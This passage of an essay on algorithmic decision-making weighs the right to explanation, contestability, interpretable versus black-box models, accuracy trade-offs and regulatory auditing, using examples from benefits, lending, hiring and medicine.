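Pamuk objects in *Beyond Transparency* that counterfactuals can help people plan but can also give officials more control over them. She imagines a child-protection system that tells parents they can keep their child if they move home or give up alcohol. The parents learn how to keep their child, but they have little choice except to obey, and they can't question why those changes matter. Vredenburgh's proposal partly avoids this problem because it requires more than a counterfactual. The organisation must state the rule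 it applied and the main considerations that justify the rule, so the parents could dispute both.

Pamuk is more concerned with holding officials to account. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. Within about six weeks, press reports put the number of revoked visas at 1,400. The department gave the students no evidence or grounds, and the public could not find out enough about the policy to challenge it. Individual reasons would have helped a student whose post the tool had misread. But the main effect of a list of suspicious phrases might have been to show other students what not to write.

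Pamuk therefore wants governments to justify each system as a whole, by standards that citizens set through politics. Buijsman has proposed that organisations publish a system's goals, error rates and biases. He now argues that such information helps people oppose a system but does little for someone treated wrongly by a generally acceptable system. Even if voters were satisfied with the office's published error rates, Ben would still not know why it refused him.

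### Contesting a decision without reasons

People may not need grounds to contest a decision. Ben could ask an official to ignore the score, collect the facts again and make a new decision. He would not need to know why the model had rated him high risk. If the score had been based on someone else's data, a careful official would probably notice.

Fresh review has limits, however. Ben must decide whether to ask for it, and Vredenburgh argues that an appeals process does nothing for people who don't know whether they should appeal. She also argues that an explanation like Ana's would be useless without somewhere to appeal. An official who works from the same faulty record may repeat the mistake unless Ben knows what to correct. If the official also refuses him without giving reasons, he is no better off than before. A fresh review can therefore replace an explanation of the model, but Ben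 still needs reasons for the final decision. This supports a narrower right than many advocates of explainable AI want. An organisation could keep its black box if a person who did not rely on it reconsidered every disputed refusal and gave reasons for the result.

People can sometimes contest a decision with evidence alone. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill jobs that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that score. Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position would not have recognised the score as evidence of anything. They would have needed to know what the test was supposed to measure and why the employers thought it relevant.

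When a method is simple, a general description of it can be enough for people to correct mistakes. The Australian government sent people debt notices after assuming that they had earned their yearly income evenly. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half was treated as earning $1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had rightly claimed benefits. Vredenburgh reports that once public campaigns had explained the calculation, people could correct mistakes without detailed reasons for their own notices. Ben's office could not give such a short description of a black-box model.

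Robbins doubts that applicants can do much with reasons. A person who learns that their debts were too high for their income can't tell whether the ratio justified a refusal. Only someone who knows lending can judge that, so Robbins would give the explanation to the person who uses the system. Vredenburgh would instead give people free expert advisers, a role that caseworkers and union representatives already play. This would make the right more expensive, but an adviser who saw many refusals could notice patterns that no single claimant would.

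Cordasco and Véliz (2026), writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, question whether self-advocacy can support a general right to reasons. To be useful for self-advocacy, an explanation must be true and independently checkable. They argue that this requirement conflicts with accuracy when the decision-maker has to discover the criteria along the way. For example, a company hiring a head of design may recognise the best candidate without being able to list criteria that an outsider could verify. If it had to choose by such a list, it might choose a worse candidate. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that when organisations owe full explanations, they owe them for the sake of legality, fairness or trust.

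This objection has little force for Ana and Ben, because a legislature normally sets the conditions for a benefit in advance. It is stronger for recruitment and promotion, but the EU's AI Act and Colorado's new law apply the same explanation requirement to employment as to public benefits.

### The double-standard objection

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque AI hold machines to a higher standard than people. They quote a researcher who thinks that loan decisions depend largely on the first few seconds and on whether the lender likes the applicant. Officials often invent their reasons afterwards, and may sincerely believe them. Even judges have wide discretion, and appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Bonezzi and colleagues, whose experiments Young (2022)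 summarises for the British Psychological Society, think that people demand less explanation from human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

Zerilli and colleagues still support a right to explanation, and they write that nobody can appeal a decision without knowing its basis. They object to demands for a model's inner workings, and they criticise a British parliamentary committee that wanted to delay some uses of neural networks until they could generate full explanations. They think an AI explanation should resemble the reasons a good official gives, such as the main factors, their relative weight and what would have changed the result. Their objection limits how much detail the office owes Ben, but the "high risk" in his letter doesn't meet even this standard.

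Hill replies in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that human and machine opacity carry different risks. Human minds work in broadly similar ways, and their prejudices are familiar. AI systems vary widely and change quickly, so they may discriminate in new ways that nobody thinks to look for. This is a good reason to examine AI more closely, but it doesn't show that Ben needs a more detailed letter than a human official would owe him. A new kind of discrimination would be easier to find in error rates for whole groups than in individual letters.

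A stated reason can also be useful when it played no part in the decision. Suppose the official refused Ana because he disliked her manner, and only then noticed her income and gave it as the reason. If she proves that she earns €1,200, he must either approve the claim or openly give another reason. Buijsman makes the related point that imperfect explanations still let other people judge a decision. A post hoc explanation of a model could work in the same way if the organisation had to reverse the decision whenever the stated reason proved false. Without that requirement, an inaccurate explanation could lead Ben to spend months disputing a factor that never mattered. The CJEU guarded against this in *Dun & Bradstreet* by insisting on an explanation of the procedure "actually applied".

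### Explaining the decision or the system

Robbins thinks that principles of "explainable AI" target the wrong thing, because the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother but not why she suddenly started dancing, because only the hitting did any harm. Likewise, a loan refusal needs an explanation even if a person makes it, but a computer's move in a board game doesn't.

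He therefore concludes that organisations should not let opaque machine learning make any decision that requires an explanation. He argues that better explanation methods would not solve the problem, because a person must already know which considerations are acceptable to judge whether a model's reasons are. Someone who knows that could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

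Ana's case fits this argument well, since the income limit is in the rules and a simple program can apply it. The catch-22 is weaker in other cases, because people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A lender may be sure that missed payments are relevant and that height isn't, but have no idea whether a missed payment should lower an applicant's score by 20 points or 50. A model can estimate that from past loans, and a loan officer can still overturn a refusal that turns out to depend on height.

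Buijsman agrees that the decision is what an organisation must be able to explain, but he thinks opaque AI can still contribute to it. He advises against systems whose output is nearly the same as the decision, such as a "high risk" score that leads straight to a refusal. He prefers systems that do a different part of the work:

- A system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them. The doctor can then explain the diagnosis entirely by the test results.
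- In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan independently, and either could send the patient for further tests. This saved work and found more cancers than the usual two radiologists. The diagnosis itself rested on the later tests.
- A health insurer's model automatically pays claims that score high enough. Employees decide the rest without AI assistance, so a person can explain every rejection.

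Ben's office could copy the insurer. The model would approve clear claims, and Ben's claim would go to a caseworker who does not see the score. If she refused it, she would have to give a reason that he could dispute. Buijsman thinks this would satisfy both the outcome-based and the procedural arguments.

The model would still affect who gets refused, because only claims that reach a caseworker can be refused. If it sent foreign-born claimants to caseworkers more often than equally eligible people born in the country, the foreign-born claimants would wait longer for their money. They would also bear more of any mistakes the caseworkers made, even if the caseworkers treated every file alike. Refusal letters would not reveal that the model sent one group to caseworkers more often. Buijsman justifies the automatic approvals by their reliability. To establish that they are also fair, the office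 would have to compare how often the model approves eligible claimants from each group.

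## The case for readable models, and what they cost in accuracy

The benefits office could also deal with Ben's complaint by using a model that people can read. If a short points system had refused him, the letter could have listed his points, and he could have checked them against his records. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She wants organisations to use them for serious decisions, such as those about bail, parole and medical treatment, instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that explanations of black boxes are unreliable and that readable models are usually just as accurate.

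### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. Suppose a lender uses a neural network and describes it to customers with a short list of rules. If the rules gave the same answer as the network for every possible applicant, the lender could replace the network with them, so if the lender still needs the network, the rules must give a different answer for at least one applicant. Rules that agree with the network for 90% of applicants are wrong about the network's decision for the other 10%, and no applicant can tell which group they are in.

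Even if an imitation agreed with the original model on every case in a real data set, that would not show how the original works, because the imitation can reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin sees this flaw in ProPublica's inference about COMPAS. Race correlates with age and criminal history, so an imitation that uses race can match a tool that doesn't. Rudin suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

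Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, formalizes the argument as a theorem. Rao measures the complexity of a model f by its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the same outputs. If an explanation g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also be a program for f, so K(f) could not exceed K(g). An explanation simpler than the model, with K(g) < K(f), must therefore differ from the model on at least one input.

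The theorem leaves open how many inputs the explanation fails on, and whether any real applicant resembles them. An explanation that failed only for impossible applicants, such as 20-year-olds with 30 years at one address, would do no harm. Program length is also a loose measure of readability, since a short program can be very hard to follow.

Rao also proves that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold for a limited range of cases. Most applicants need no more than that. The statement "with no missed payment, you would have got the loan" is exactly true of a neural network if the lender changed that entry, reran the network and got an approval, though it is incomplete and the applicant may read too much into it. Rudin's argument is therefore strong against a list of rules that supposedly describes a whole black box, but much weaker against counterfactuals, which the CJEU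 suggested could be enough for a credit profile.

Some of Rudin's other objections would hold even if every explanation were perfect. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and staff make typing errors when they enter them. If one entry in a hundred is wrong, about 73% of questionnaires contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and she thinks many may not know that it is left out. A judge using a points system on paper would see that it was missing.

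### Readable by default

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) share Rudin's low opinion of post hoc explanations, which they call "insincere-by-design". They defend that charge against the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who thinks a bank owes a refused applicant a legitimate reason that fits the data, but not necessarily the one that led to the refusal.

Babic and Cohen reply that people plan around the reasons they hear. They imagine two pilots flying one behind the other. If the leader slows because of thick cloud but says it was to close the distance between them, the pilot behind won't expect the leader to slow in the next cloud, and they may collide. An acceptable reason can also hide an unacceptable pattern. If a judge gives Black defendants longer sentences, citing their lack of remorse, but never holds a lack of remorse against white defendants,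 each judgment still looks proper on its own.

Courts tolerate some of this in human judges, since people often don't know their own motives. Babic and Cohen see no reason to extend that tolerance to software, because an interpretable model always shows which inputs produced its output. This partly answers the double-standard objection, since it is reasonable to ask more of a machine than of an official when only the machine can meet the demand.

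They nevertheless oppose a general ban on black boxes. They accept that readable models are sometimes less accurate, especially with thousands of inputs or with inputs such as pixels, and they fear that a ban would hold back innovation. They propose that an organisation should use a simple model unless it has evidence that an opaque one would suit the task better.

Babic and Cohen might require a readable model in criminal justice and the allocation of donated organs, even if everyone agreed that it made worse choices. Worse choices could do serious harm, since another patient may die if an organ goes to the wrong one. Whether a readable model is worth that harm depends partly on how much worse its choices would be.

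### Why a simple model may do as well

Data about people are noisy. Two borrowers with identical records can have different outcomes because one loses a job, which no model can predict from the records. Semenova, Chen, Rudin and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that such noise makes a simple model more likely to match the best complex one.

Their argument uses the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film in which several people describe the same killing differently. The set contains all the models that predict almost as well as the best one:

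Rashomon set = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(best model in F) + θ }

Here F is the class of models being considered, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and θ is a small margin. If the best model is wrong about 20% of applicants and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong about at most 21%. A larger set is more likely to include a simple model.

Noise enlarges the set's share of the class because it leads analysts to choose simpler classes. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of cases, and chance then reverses 20% of all outcomes. The model is now wrong about 26% of cases, made up of 8% it already had wrong and 18% it had right before the outcomes were reversed. A right-or-wrong result with error rate L has variance L(1 − L), so the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Higher variance makes it easier for a complex model to fit accidents in the past cases and then do badly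 on new ones. An analyst who tests the model on held-back cases will notice the drop in accuracy and switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.

A larger share of the models in the simpler class is nearly as good as the best. Semenova and colleagues prove this for decision trees under certain assumptions and observe it in 19 datasets. The analyst can then search the good models for an even simpler one. The 20% in the example is realistic, because Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that 8 to 38.5% of the recorded outcomes in real datasets are noisy.

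The argument makes a good simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one, and it becomes weaker as the amount of data grows. Semenova and colleagues derive a limit on how much worse a nearly optimal model can do on new cases than on past ones. Its main term is

√( 2σ² × log(|R| / δ) / n )

where σ² is the variance, |R| is the number of models in the Rashomon set, δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and n is the number of past cases. Other things equal, a hundred times as many cases make this term ten times smaller. A bank with ten million past loans can therefore use a more complex model safely than one with a hundred thousand.

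Equally accurate models can also disagree about individuals, and Semenova and colleagues find that this disagreement tends to grow as the data get noisier. A lender that replaced its neural network with an equally accurate points system could explain exactly how the new system works to everyone it refused, but the old network would have approved some of those people.

### The price of simplicity

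Babic and Cohen also set out an argument from the other side, which they take from Dziugaite and colleagues. Requiring a readable model restricts the search to a part of all possible models. The best model in that part can't be better than the best model overall, and may be worse. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, propose a way to measure the loss. For each level of complexity k, one looks for the most accurate model allowed:

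minimise error(m) subject to complexity(m) ≤ k

A formula's complexity might be its number of inputs, and a decision tree's might be its number of splits. Finding the most accurate model with complexity at most k, for every k, gives a curve that shows how much accuracy each additional input would add.

Bertsimas and colleagues illustrate their approach by estimating a child's age from height and weight. The mean squared error is 2.04 with neither input and 0.25 with both. Their figures imply that the best formula using height alone would have an error of about 0.42, so height alone achieves most of the reduction. Short models often do well because the inputs they leave out largely repeat information in the inputs they keep.

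The more accurate formula is also odd to read:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

The inputs are on a standardised scale. The formula subtracts for weight, even though older children generally weigh more, because it compares children of the same height. Using the weight term alone would give an error of 4.74, more than twice the error from ignoring both inputs. Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that the number of inputs is an incomplete measure of readability, and they also consider how accurate a model is at each step as a person reads it. A refusal letter that quoted only one term of a two-term formula could be just as misleading.

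Rao's theorem also implies that if the best available predictor is complex, a much simpler replacement must treat some applicants differently, just as a simpler explanation must misdescribe some. Rao also proves that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities with explanations that are both understandable to people and negligibly inaccurate. Rudin would give up the unrestricted capabilities and doubts that much would be lost.

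The two theories are compatible. The best model of any kind can't be less accurate than the best simple one on a fixed set of past cases, but it can be less accurate on new cases if it has fitted chance patterns in the old ones. Rudin and colleagues add that analysts seldom work with fixed data. Analysts look at what a model has learned, notice something strange, correct the data and fit the model again, which is easier when they can read the model.

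Rudin's example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid from records that included cable accounts going back to the 1890s. Different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Reading the models exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. No parallel team worked with black-box models, so the project shows that readability can improve accuracy but not how often it does.

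Rudin and colleagues see no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but they concede that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how small a model must be to count as readable.

### Measurements on tables of data

Early comparisons produced evidence for both sides. Rudin points out that three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in courts. She adds that a company can hardly charge for each use of three published rules, so courts may be using COMPAS for reasons other than accuracy.

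INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports that a readable model would have been no less accurate than a black box on almost 70% of nearly 100 datasets. The article appears to have reversed the result. In the study behind it, the best black box beat the best readable model on 69% of 90 datasets. Most of the differences were small, but a few were very large.

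That test put readable models at a disadvantage by limiting each one to seven elements, such as seven rules or seven inputs. The researchers also picked the best performer of each type on the test data itself, which slightly favored the black boxes because there were more of them to pick from. The accuracy gap tended to be smaller in noisier datasets, as Semenova and colleagues would expect, and larger where a simple weighted sum separated the two outcomes poorly. Training the readable model to imitate the black box, instead of fitting it to the original outcomes, recovered a little of the lost accuracy on average.

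*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) examined two public-policy tasks in more detail. The first was to predict which Portuguese students would fail the final year, using 1,044 student records and assuming a school could tutor a quarter of the students. The second was to predict which homes in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, using 21,613 sales and assuming tax assessors could inspect a quarter of the homes. The researchers trained three black boxes and four readable models for each task.

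| Task | Measure | Best readable model | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Accuracy over all cases | 88% | 89% |
| Students | Precision in the highest-ranked quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Homes | Accuracy over all cases | 88% | 89% |
| Homes | Precision in the highest-ranked quarter | 78% | 85% |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the group the model is looking for. It matters more to the assessors than overall accuracy because they visit only the homes at the top of the list. Of every 100 homes flagged there, about 85 would be correct with the black box and about 78 with the readable model. The models differ much less in overall accuracy, so an organisation comparing models should use the measure that matches its decision. The black box with this advantage was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A random forest was correct on only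 about 78 in 100, the same as a single decision tree.

Recent comparisons include a stronger readable model, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) from Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes it as a modern generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input. The invented lender's formula also does this, but only with straight lines, such as 10 points for every year at an address. An EBM learns a curve from the data. It might give 25 points for the first two years, 10 for the next three and nothing after that. Because the contributions add up exactly to the score, the lender can state them without SHAP or any other approximation.

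*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets by their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The EBM had the highest average, 0.9188, ahead of two black boxes, LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168). Its lead came from 16 artificial datasets. Based on the published averages, it was about 0.001 behind LightGBM on the 24 real ones, a gap hardly any organisation would notice.

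The same comparison includes two readable models that are more compact than the EBM. They scored 0.9105 and 0.9048, which is 0.006 to 0.014 below the three leaders. The readable model that lost no accuracy, the EBM, was therefore not the easiest to read. An EBM for the fraud-detection system described earlier would have 87 curves, one for each input. An analyst could look up any of them, and the explanation of a single blocked payment would be exact, but nobody could keep the whole model in mind. An EBM meets Rudin's demand for explanations that match the model, but it does not give a claimant like Ben a rule short enough to work through on paper.

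A study of heart-disease screening, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), set 0.005 in advance as the smallest difference in score that would matter. The EBM scored 0.8430, and the best of nine alternatives, a large neural network for tables called TabICL, scored 0.8440. The EBM took a tenth of a second to make predictions for the 88,413 people in the test, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes.

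The study attributes high reported accuracy to target leakage, in which an input partly reveals the answer. An example is predicting a diagnosis from a medicine that doctors prescribe only after making that diagnosis. Bell and colleagues also found a leak in their student data, where the counts of absences and past failures included the year they were trying to predict. A leak can inflate a model's apparent accuracy by far more than the models in these tests differed from one another. This supports Rudin's view that understanding the data matters more than choosing the most powerful algorithm.

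In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets, without comparing them with black boxes. For predicting quantities, EBMs and a method that searches for short formulas did best fairly consistently. For yes-or-no outcomes, which include most of the decisions that explanation laws cover, no method was reliably ahead, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't predict which would do best. An organisation such as a lender would therefore have to try several methods rather than simply adopt the EBM. Billa and colleagues also found that methods designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

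For tables of data about people, some kind of readable model usually comes within about a percentage point of the best black box's accuracy. That difference can still matter, because one percentage point is 1,000 more mistakes in 100,000 decisions, and on the occasional task the loss is much larger than average. The practical answer is to train both kinds of model on the organisation's own data and measure the difference, which Babic and Cohen's presumption would in effect require.

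### Whether people can read readable models

Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understand readable models better than black boxes, and the results were unfavourable. They recruited 168 school workers and 168 real estate workers. Each participant used one readable model and one black box, in random order, and saw a general description of each, including which inputs mattered most overall. With the readable model they also saw its formula or a diagram of its decision tree. With the black box they saw either a SHAP chart or no further information.

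The participants then predicted the model's output for a particular student or home and named the model's most important input. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was. On average, they did no better on either task with readable models than with black boxes, and they found the readable models more confusing. In the school group, the best predictions came from people who had a black box and no SHAP chart. People who saw a decision tree often named the input at the top as the most important, even when it wasn't.

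Bell and colleagues suggest that additional detail overwhelmed the participants. But the whole survey took about nine or ten minutes, and each person predicted only one case per model. Some also misunderstood the question about the most important input, which was about the whole model rather than the single case in front of them. More importantly, nobody had to find a mistake or challenge a decision. Someone with the lender's formula and a wrongly recorded missed payment can calculate that correcting the record adds 50 points, even if they couldn't have guessed the score at a glance. The experiment casts doubt on the idea that readable models are self-explanatory, but it did not test whether they are easier to check.

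People who have to defend a result seem to value readable models. Hammann and Wouters (2025), in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, gave cost experts at a German car manufacturer several versions of a task from their own work, estimating what a new product would cost. The most accurate model was a complex one that combined many decision trees. In most situations, the experts preferred the less accurate alternatives, which were a linear formula and a method that starts from similar past products.

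Explainability mattered more to the professionals when a project was unpredictable, the estimate was for a complete product, costs were far from the target or development was at an early stage. Hammann and Wouters argue that experts who lack information want to question the model, compare its result with their own judgement and justify it to colleagues. The study shows that professionals will give up some accuracy for this, but it does not show that their final estimates were any better. The manufacturer also bears the consequences of its own bad estimates, whereas when a lender accepts a less accurate model, some of the additional mistakes harm applicants, who had no say in the choice.

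### Images, text and language models

The accuracy gap is small on tables, but not on every kind of data. Rudin and colleagues distinguish tables, where each entry is meaningful by itself, from raw data such as images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word means little. Neural networks have a clear advantage on raw data. INSEAD Knowledge accepts that a black box may be the only feasible choice for tasks such as face recognition, diagnosis from medical images and generative AI.

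A common way to explain an image classifier is a heat map of the parts of the picture that influenced it. Rudin shows that such a map can identify those parts without showing how the network used them. For a photograph of a husky, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

Rudin and colleagues prefer networks designed to be more readable, for example by comparing a new image with known cases, and they report that such networks match the accuracy of black boxes even on difficult image tests. But people can follow only part of the calculation. A doctor could see which earlier scan the network rated as similar and disagree with the comparison, but couldn't recalculate the similarity. Garouani and colleagues describe another approach, in which developers build known rules into a neural network during training, but they say working versions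 are mostly demonstrations.

Large language models are even harder to replace with the readable models Rudin recommends. If an employer has a language model read application letters and rank the candidates, no short formula is likely to reproduce the ranking. The model can write reasons for its choices, but these are also post hoc explanations, and the tests by Mayne and colleagues showed how little they can reveal about a model's other answers. Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations is therefore most serious for language models.

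Language models can do better when a decision follows written rules, as the leading ones did in Arunkumar V's housing test. But those rules were explicit enough for a program to check the answers, so an ordinary program could also have made the decisions.

An organisation can sometimes divide the work between a language model and a simple program. The language model could read Ana's payslips and enter her monthly income, and the program could compare that figure with the €1,200 limit. Ana could check the income against her payslips and the comparison against the rule without knowing how the language model works. A lender with a points system could divide the work the same way. It would lose any useful information in the documents that the points system has no entry for, and it would again have to test on its own cases whether that loss is small.

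## The case for judging AI by its results

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Doctors rely on both drugs because patients who take them do better. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses examples like these to argue that good evidence of accuracy can matter more than an explanation. By the same reasoning, a lender could use a black-box model that had passed thorough tests, and regulators would check the tests instead of requiring the lender to explain the model's decisions.

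### Evidence before mechanism

London also warns against relying too much on explanations, because medical theories have often been plausible and wrong. For example, irregular heartbeats often precede sudden death, so in the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress them. The drugs did suppress them, and doctors discovered the mistake only when a large trial compared deaths and found that patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

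Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) apply similar reasoning to post hoc explanations in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. Like Rudin, they object that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output but not what the network detected there. When a map highlights part of an X-ray, doctors tend to assume that the network detected what they would have looked for. They think such explanations can help developers find faults in a model but cannot assure a doctor that a particular diagnosis is right. They want hospitals to rely on rigorous validation, meaning tests on patients whose data the developers did not use, including patients from other hospitals.

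Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google, has made the same case for AI in general. According to *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022), he raises the double-standard objection and proposes judging a system's credibility by observing its outputs over time.

This position is strongest when the alternative to the black box makes more mistakes. Suppose a bank's loan officers refuse 900 of every 10,000 applicants who would have repaid, and a black-box model would refuse only 600. If the bank keeps the loan officers because they can give reasons, it turns away 300 more good borrowers, most of whom would probably prefer a loan to an explanation.

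### Whether this person is an exception

A test or trial measures how well something works on average, but the person affected may be an exception. If a model is right about 95% of applicants, a rejected applicant still can't tell whether they are among the other 5%.

Doctors face the same problem with drugs, but they can usually watch how the patient responds and change the treatment if it fails. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. A patient can also decline a drug, and the doctor prescribes it for the patient's benefit, whereas a lender refuses an applicant to protect itself. London's comparison is therefore more convincing for an AI system that helps a doctor make a diagnosis than for one that refuses people loans or benefits.

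Explanations can help identify exceptions when a person who knows the reason for a refusal can recognise a mistake, such as a wrongly recorded missed payment. London's supporters could reply that explanations seldom identify exceptions either, and they would be right in cases where the person has no information beyond what the model used.

A model that is usually right can still be wrong about a whole group of people. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a neural network trained in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed. It rated patients who also had asthma as less likely to die, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals had sent most of these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved them, and the network had learned only that they survived. A hospital that relied on its predictions would have sent such patients home.

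The usual test on held-back past records could have missed this fault, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care and survived. A trial in which the network decided admissions would have exposed the fault, but it would also have harmed some patients. Looking at how the network treated asthma revealed the fault without harming anyone. London's own proposal deals with part of this problem by restricting each system to the specific task for which it has been validated. Predicting who survived under past care is a different task from deciding who can safely go without that care.

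### A regulator, a lender and a model too complex to read

Regulators have a further difficulty that doctors mostly avoid, which is that the organisation that builds the model may not want what they want. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse this conflict mathematically. In their model, a lender has data x about each applicant and wants a scoring function f that predicts repayment y as accurately as possible. It therefore minimises the average of

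(y − f(x))²

The regulator also cares about accuracy, but subtracts a penalty for unequal scores:

penalty = λ × (average score of the majority − average score of the minority)

λ measures how much the regulator dislikes the gap. If the lender uses a complex model with hundreds of inputs, the regulator cannot read f. She can only look at a summary, the straight-line formula in a few chosen variables that comes closest to the model's scores. This summary is a post hoc explanation, but it describes the whole model and is meant for the regulator, not an applicant.

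The regulator can then choose between two policies. She can ban complex models and allow only short formulas, in which case she can read the lender's formula and set every weight in it. The lender then does exactly what she wants, but the formula ignores most of the available information. Alternatively, she can allow any model as long as its summary has the weights she has chosen. The lender then controls everything that the summary leaves out:

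score = part covered by the summary (set by the regulator) + remainder (set by the lender)

Blattner and colleagues illustrate the second policy with a company that lets a manager use an algorithm to screen job applicants. Suppose the algorithm considers whether applicants have a college degree or gaps in their employment history. If the company sees a summary based only on degrees, it can decide how much a degree counts, but the manager still decides how much gaps count. If women have more gaps than men, the algorithm can still disadvantage women.

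Which policy is better for the regulator depends on two average squared errors. The first, D, is the part of the disagreement between regulator and lender that the summary doesn't capture. The second, M, is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a short formula doesn't capture. Allowing complex models is better if D is smaller than M, and full transparency is better if D is larger.

Suppose the regulator's only objection is that the lender deducts too many points from applicants who have lived at their address for a short time. A summary that includes years at address captures the whole disagreement, so D is zero, and banning complex models would only reduce accuracy. But if the disagreement involves hundreds of shopping habits that no short summary can describe, so that D is 9 and M is only 4, the regulator should insist on the short formula. Full transparency is best when the lender's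 aims differ from the regulator's in large or complicated ways, or when simple models lose little accuracy.

Banning flexible models can create a conflict between a model's buyer and its seller that would not otherwise exist. Blattner and colleagues imagine a hospital that buys a diagnostic model from a company whose patients differ, on average, from its own. A model flexible enough to be right about every kind of patient suits both. A simple model has to compromise between kinds of patient, and the company would choose the compromise that best fits its own patients. This argument assumes plenty of data on each kind of patient, but data on small groups is often scarce.

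### Choosing what to audit

A summary is useful only if it contains the right variables. Blattner and colleagues show that a regulator should generally pick the variables that best describe her disagreement with the lender. Standard explanation tools instead pick the ones that account for most of a model's behaviour. If she is worried about a gap between groups, she needs the variables that best predict which group a person belongs to, even if they are poor predictors of repayment.

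In the hiring example, about half the applicants have a degree and fewer have employment gaps, so a general summary would focus on degrees. If the company and the manager agree about degrees but disagree about gaps, that summary would leave out gaps, the only thing the company needs to check.

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 American credit files for people who opened a credit card in 2012. They used 518 variables to predict whether each person would default within two years, training their models on 80% of the files and testing them on the rest. The complex model was XGBoost, a black box. The simple models were formulas with five variables, and the summaries also used five. In the simulation, the lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The table shows how much more often the lender approved majority applicants than minority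 applicants, the difference between the groups' average predicted chances of repayment, and the mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Gap in average score (percentage points) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, summary aimed at group gaps | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
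| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

The audited complex models were more accurate than either simple model and had smaller approval gaps. The general summary mostly used signs of past trouble, such as the share of a person's accounts that had ever been in arrears. The targeted summary added signs of access to credit, such as a person's average card limit, which differed more between the groups.

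The simple models did better than some descriptions of the study suggest. Blattner and colleagues write in the introduction to their latest version, from May 2024, that a very simple model reduced the approval gap by only 1.0 point. But their detailed results show that the regulator's simple model reduced the gap by 3.5 points, to 1.0 point, and the lender's simple model reduced it by 2.7 points. The regulator's simple model also had the smallest gap in average scores of the five models, which matters if the lender uses scores to set interest rates as well as to approve loans.

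The test also doesn't show that lenders need black boxes. A linear formula with all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, so it achieved about 85% of the complex model's improvement over the lender's five-variable formula. Most of the accuracy the simple models lost was therefore due to the five-variable limit. Like an EBM, the longer formula is too big to remember but gives an exact explanation of each score.

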